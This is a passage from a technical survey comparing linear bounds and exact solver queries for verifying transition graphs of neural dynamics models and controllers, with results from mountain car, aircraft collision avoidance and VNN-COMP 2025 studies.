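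### Cells that share a face

If cells are closed, a state on a shared face belongs to both neighbours. Suppose the model leaves a coordinate unchanged. A source cell that covers [−1, 1] in that coordinate then has next states in [−1, 1], which touch the cells on both sides. This gives three candidate next cells for one unchanged coordinate and 3⁶ = 729 for six, although the state never moves. The graph is sound, but a search can cross the whole grid from neighbour to neighbour, so the search can't prove that the system stays where it is.

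With half-open cells such as [−1, 1), the only real successor is the source cell. But solvers accept only ≤ and ≥, so an exact query must treat both cells as closed, and it again finds the points where they touch. Replacing y < 3 with y ≤ 2.999999 is unsafe because a next state of 2.9999995 would then lie in no target cell, and the graph could lose a real transition. The gap may also have no effect if the solver's tolerance is larger than 0.000001.

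Closing the cells and accepting the extra transitions is therefore safer. When the model copies a coordinate without arithmetic, a tool can copy its interval number too. This is sound for half-open cells and removes the false neighbours, because copying involves no rounding.

### What the remedies guarantee

| Remedy | Covers the verifier's rounding | Covers the model's rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding in the verifier only | Yes | No |
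| Margin larger than the total error of both | Yes | Yes, for the stated number format |
| Exact check of the solver's proof | Yes | No |
| Analysis of the model's floating-point code | Only if the analysis is itself sound | Yes, for that code |

A margin works like the allowance for model error. If the deployed network's output differs from f(x) by at most D everywhere in the source cell, we enlarge the enclosure by D and by the verifier's own error. For a pair query, we enlarge the target instead. Murray computes D layer by layer, after checking that no number can become too large for the format:

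D_new = α·D_old + β

Here α is slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β bounds the rounding errors that the layer adds. The method covers ReLU but not tanh, because computing tanh introduces rounding errors of its own. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

Such a margin can have little effect on the graph. In the two-neuron example, 32-bit rounding changes f1 by at most about 10^-6, and the nine successors stay the same for any enlargement below 0.25. However, the margin has to come from a proven error bound. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger region and hoping that this is enough, because a network can amplify rounding errors.

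To check a solver's proof, a separate program repeats the multiplications and additions in exact fractions. For branch and bound, the program needs a contradiction for every leaf and must also confirm that the leaves cover the whole source cell. If the check fails, the transition stays. This check would reject the wrong "no" in Zombori and colleagues' example, because the exact sum is 1. The neuron bounds in the constraints must be checked too, since an exact proof from wrong bounds doesn't rule out the transition. Even a correct proof doesn't account for rounding in the deployed model, which still requires a margin.

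Another option is to analyze the code that runs the model. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 neural network verification problems. In its basic setting, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly, gave no wrong answers, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another verifier, PeSCo, reported ten false properties as true.

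Networks that use only integers avoid floating-point rounding in the deployed model. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas base their constraints on the exact results of the integer operations, so the constraints match the deployed model's arithmetic. If the MILP solver uses floating point, its findings that no solution exists still need checking.

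## Measured tightness and running time

To choose between linear bounds and exact queries, we need to know how many spurious transitions the bounds leave, how long removing them takes, and whether removing them changes what we can prove. Each experiment below measures part of this, but none runs both methods on the same partition of a neural dynamics model and counts the spurious transitions. The closest, from 2019, compares two complete verifiers on a neural controller.

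### Two complete verifiers on one grid

The controller study mentioned earlier, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* by Julian and Kochenderfer, is about the mountain car, a standard control problem. The car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. Its state is its position and speed. The controller is a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, which scores three actions and picks the highest-scoring one.

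Finding the controller's possible actions in each of the 341,523 cells takes three yes-or-no queries per cell, or about a million in total. All three methods ran on a single CPU:

| Method | Total time | Time per cell | Actions found, summed over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 172.9 s | 0.5 ms | 344,126 (one missing) |
| ReluVal | 72.99 s | 0.2 ms | 344,127 |
| Reluplex | 57,360 s | 170 ms | 344,130 (three spurious) |

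ReluVal was almost 800 times as fast as Reluplex. Both are old tools, and both ran a complete search, since ReluVal keeps refining its bounds by splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The speedup therefore doesn't measure how linear bounds compare with exact queries. The table also doesn't show how many of the million queries a single pass of CROWN would have settled, or how long a MILP solver would have taken.

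The action counts suggest that most of the queries were easy. Every cell has at least one possible action, so 344,127 actions in 341,523 cells means only 2,604 additional actions. At least 99.2% of the cells therefore have a single action that applies throughout the cell. Dynamics models offer fewer easy queries, because even a model that is exactly linear on a cell usually sends it to several target cells.

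Once they had the actions, Julian and Kochenderfer computed the reachable cells in a few seconds. They used the known equations of motion to bound the next position, the next speed and the difference between the two. These bounds form a box with upper and lower limits in one extra direction.

The final result was still conservative. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a random disturbance of up to w to the action, they could prove that the car always reaches the goal for w up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the car's push, the car reached the goal for all w below 0.5. Simulations can't prove that 0.5 is the true limit. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to approximation errors and suggest using smaller cells. A better network verifier would not have helped, because ReluVal had already found the exact set of actions for each cell.

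### Thirty-three million queries about aircraft

The second example in the same paper is a simplified collision avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The state consists of the altitude difference to the other aircraft, the pilot's own climb rate, the seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally, and the previous advice. The system has nine possible pieces of advice and uses a separate network for each possible previous advice. Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 neurons and nine outputs.

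The grid has 3.65 million cells, and checking every piece of advice in every cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 CPU-hours, or 0.17 seconds per cell. The mountain car took the same time per cell, but the total here was 11 times as long because there were 11 times as many cells. Each query took 19 milliseconds, compared with 56 for the mountain car, on networks with two thirds as many neurons. The time to the meeting takes only whole-number values, so two inputs vary within a cell, as in the mountain car example.

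Julian and Kochenderfer used the resulting graph to prove that the aircraft never come dangerously close, as long as the pilot's acceleration stays within the assumed limits. The proof failed when they allowed accelerations of up to half that of gravity, and also when the pilot could react up to three seconds late. For the late reactions, they describe a sequence of reversed advice that actually ends in a near-collision, so tighter bounds could not have restored the proof. The proof succeeded again with a rule against reversing the advice more than once.

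Changing the assumptions about the pilot does not change the networks, so the 175 hours of queries did not have to be repeated for each variant. With a neural dynamics model, the queries would have to be repeated if the changed assumption required retraining the model.

### MILP ranges and the shape of the cells

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities computed by a ReLU network. For each region of states, they solve two MILPs per action to find the lowest and highest scores the network can give that action. They convert these bounds into an interval for the action's probability. If any interval is wider than a threshold φ, they split the region.

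The procedure runs the network on 1,000 sampled states before solving any MILPs. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, the region needs a split and the MILPs are unnecessary. Otherwise the MILPs are still needed, because sampling can't prove that the probability interval is narrow enough.

The regions can be boxes, octagons or more general polyhedra. The networks have two hidden layers, with 32 neurons each for a bouncing ball and 64 each for the other systems. The experiments ran on a PC with four cores, and the time per region below is the total time divided by the number of regions:

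| System and number of steps | Shape | φ | Regions | Upper bound on failure probability | Total time | Time per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 | boxes | 0.1 | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 min | 0.3 s |
| Bouncing ball, 20 | octagons | 0.1 | 13,437 | 0 | 111 min | 0.5 s |
| Cruise control, 7 | boxes | 0.5 | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 min | 1.0 s |
| Cruise control, 7 | boxes | 0.33 | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 min | 0.9 s |
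| Cruise control, 7 | octagons | 0.33 | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 min | 1.2 s |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 | boxes | 0.5 | 5,436 | 0.057 | 69 min | 0.8 s |

The time per region is thousands of times longer than ReluVal's 0.2 milliseconds per cell, but it includes sampling, splitting, computing the next states with further MILPs and solving the final probabilistic model. The MILP encoding also uses one large constant M as the bound for all neurons. Sosnin and Tsay's experiments suggest that tighter bounds for each neuron could make such problems faster to solve.

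For cruise control with boxes, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 almost tripled the number of regions and the running time, and reduced the bound on the failure probability by a factor of four. The shape of the regions could matter even more. In one variant, Bacci and Parker saved time by merging a new region into an earlier one that contained it. With this variant, the bound for the bouncing ball was 0.63 with boxes and 0 with octagons, although the running times were similar (30 and 33 minutes). Both runs used the same method to analyze the network, so the improvement came from the shape.

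More general polyhedra did not help further. With merging and φ = 0.33, they gave a bound of 0.47 for cruise control, compared with 0.084 for boxes and 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that these polyhedra grouped large areas of the state space, which eventually overlapped the unsafe states.

Even exact ranges for the scores can give loose bounds on the probabilities. Suppose two actions have scores that both range from 0 to 2 over a region but are equal at every state, so each action always has probability 0.5. If we bound the scores separately, we have to allow for one score being 2 while the other is 0, which gives each probability a range of 0.12 to 0.88. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so a MILP that bounds the difference would give the exact range. Bounding the direction f2 − f1 gave the same improvement in the two-neuron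 example.

### An exact search for every pair of cells

*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a solver on every pair of cells. The system is a simulated robot moving in a plane with obstacles. A controller with three hidden layers and 32 neurons in total steers the robot using distance readings. Gaussian noise disturbs each step.

For each pair of cells, the method uses binary search to find an upper bound on the transition probability. At each step, the solver checks whether any state in the source cell could reach the target cell with probability q or more. If none could, q is a valid upper bound and the next step uses a smaller value; otherwise, it uses a larger one. Narrowing the bound to within 0.01 takes seven solver calls per pair, so 100 cells would need 70,000 calls and 10,000 cells would need 700 million. The study tests a coarse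 partition and reports no running times.

Exact solver answers can still produce loose bounds because the encoding replaces the probability of landing in a cell with a simpler quantity that keeps the constraints convex. It computes the probability of landing on the correct side of each face separately and takes the smallest. For example, if the expected next position is at the corner of a large square cell, the robot lands in the cell with a probability of about 0.25. But it has a probability of 0.5 of being on the correct side of each of the two nearest faces, so the solver can't bring the bound below 0.5.

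Adding up the bounds for several targets introduces another error. Suppose a source cell has two distant targets, each with an upper bound of 0.9 because some states almost always go to one and other states almost always go to the other. Adding the bounds gives 1.8. The study instead merges two such targets into one node if no state's probabilities of reaching them both exceed a small value p. With p = 0.01, the merged bound is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91.

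For one cell, the study compares the computed bounds with the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated trajectories. All the bounds were above the simulated rate, as they should be, but the gap grew with the number of steps. Comparing only transition counts or one-step probabilities would not show this growth. Merging targets and splitting a cell both narrowed the gap.

### The 2025 competition

Kaulen and colleagues report newer results for single queries from VNN-COMP 2025. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with conflict learning, a technique from SAT solvers. The organizers observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU.

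Most of the competition's networks have far more inputs than a model on a grid could have. The following benchmarks are closer to dynamics models, and the table gives the number of queries that each tool solved:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
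| Randomly generated lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 18 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | no result |
| Stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 80 | 80 | no result | no result | no result |

The last two benchmarks include the system's dynamics in the network. For the quadrotor, the dynamics are a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations, so the problem includes a neural dynamics model. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a score, and its developers had proposed the benchmark. They also say that a new method for discarding parts of the input during branch and bound can cut the running time by more than half on a similar problem, verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

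The results show that current tools can settle difficult questions about small control networks. They are much weaker evidence of how fast the tools would process a grid.

The competition gives no credit for speed within the time limit. For ACAS Xu, the limit was 116 seconds per query, which lets all 186 queries fit into six hours. At the same limit, a million queries could take up to 3.7 years.

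Start-up also accounts for most of the running time on many easy queries. On the first ACAS Xu property, α,β-CROWN typically took about eight seconds per network, and Kaulen and colleagues measured its start-up time as 6.0 seconds. A grid needs only one start-up, so these times overstate the running time per cell. The organizers list batch processing of queries among their ideas for future competitions.

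For two sets of image classifiers, the developers of α,β-CROWN made the benchmark harder by removing every query that plain CROWN could verify. The competition results are therefore more informative about queries that the bounds leave undecided. On a grid, the queries that plain CROWN can verify may well be the majority.

Another benchmark tests whether verifiers give false proofs, using 50 queries that each have a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers also designed the benchmark. In a transition graph, each false proof would delete a real transition.

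### How dimension, cell size and width change the balance

How much exact queries can help depends largely on the number of unstable neurons per cell, and we can bound the average of this number for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose we divide each of the d state coordinates into n equal intervals, which gives n^d cells. A neuron in the first layer has a linear input z, so its kink is the flat surface z = 0.

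To count the cells that this surface can cross, follow a diagonal row of cells in a direction in which z never decreases. The highest value of z in one cell is the lowest value in the next, so z can change sign inside only one cell of the row. There are n^d − (n − 1)^d such rows. The neuron is therefore unstable in at most this many cells, or a share of

1 − (1 − 1/n)^d

of the grid. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a limit on the average number of unstable neurons per cell. For a layer of 150 neurons and a grid of a million cells, the limits are:

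| State coordinates | Intervals per coordinate | Share of cells in which a given neuron is unstable | Average number of unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | at most 0.2% | at most 0.3 |
| 3 | 100 | at most 3% | at most 4.5 |
| 6 | 10 | at most 47% | at most 70 |

In two dimensions, most cells have no unstable neurons, so branch and bound rarely has to split. In six dimensions, the same number of cells can leave almost half of the neurons unstable, so the bounds are likely to be looser and exact queries may need many splits.

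Doubling the width of the layer doubles the limit on the average. Halving the width of the cells roughly halves the limit in three dimensions, from 4.5 to 2.2, but requires eight times as many cells. In six dimensions, it lowers the limit from 70 to 40 and requires 64 times as many cells. Adams and colleagues used a five-dimensional grid of about 15,000 cells. If those cells were spread evenly, a first-layer neuron could be unstable in up to 55% of them.

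In deeper layers the kinks bend and can cross more cells, so the limit no longer applies, but it is still a useful rough guide. A uniform grid with as many cells as the mountain car's would have 584 intervals per coordinate. If all 150 neurons had straight kinks, the average would be at most 0.5 unstable neurons per cell, which would help explain why ReluVal was so fast.

We can also compare the time for exact queries with the time for a finer grid. Halving every side of a cell replaces one enclosure with 2^d. If an enclosure takes e seconds and a cell needs m exact queries of q seconds each, the exact queries add less time than the finer grid when

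m·q < (2^d − 1)·e.

With one grouped query per cell and an enclosure time of one millisecond, the query has to take less than 3 milliseconds in two dimensions, 7 in three and 63 in six. ReluVal's average of 0.07 milliseconds per mountain car query would meet all three limits, while Reluplex's average of 56 milliseconds would meet only the six-dimensional limit. These averages come from a different kind of query on a controller, but they show that the choice of verifier can reverse the result.

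Faster hardware also lowers the limit, which in six dimensions falls from 63 to about 3 milliseconds if a GPU computes an enclosure in 50 microseconds. The formula covers only the time to compute transitions, not the other drawbacks and benefits of a finer grid.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A direct comparison would use the same neural dynamics model, cells, and property to prove for every method. It should include at least interval arithmetic, plain CROWN, CROWN with optimized slopes, CROWN with extra directions, and the combined method with exact queries. The studies above lack three groups of measurements.

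For each source cell, the test should record how many target cells each method keeps and how many of those have a checked witness. If all exact queries finish, the difference between the two counts is the number of spurious transitions. If some time out, the number of real transitions lies between the two counts. The results should also show how the counts vary between cells, because a few cells at the edge of an unsafe region may matter more than the average.

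Running a complete verifier on every cell of a large grid may take too long. Running it on 1,000 randomly chosen source cells would estimate the share of cells with at least one spurious transition to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The test should report the times for start-up, enclosures, sampling and exact queries separately, along with the median time per cell and the times for the slowest 1% of cells. Linear bounds should run in batches on a GPU, and MILP should run from a shared list of queries on processor cores, so that each tool runs in the way that suits it. VNN-COMP already lets teams choose between machines of equal cost, and the same rule would work here.

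The test should record the share of starting cells for which each graph proves the property, the share with a real trajectory that violates it, and the share left undecided. The analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak left 38.7% of the state space undecided. Exact queries on the same grid would show how much of that share came from loose bounds and how much from the size of the cells.

The verdict also allows a comparison at equal running time. If exact queries on a coarse grid take an hour, the test should also run linear bounds for an hour on a finer grid and compare the shares that each method proves. Repeating this for two to six state coordinates, several cell sizes and several network widths would show when each method proves more. Recording the number of unstable neurons in each cell would help explain the differences. The competition's control benchmarks could supply some of the models, since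 they already contain the dynamics in network form.
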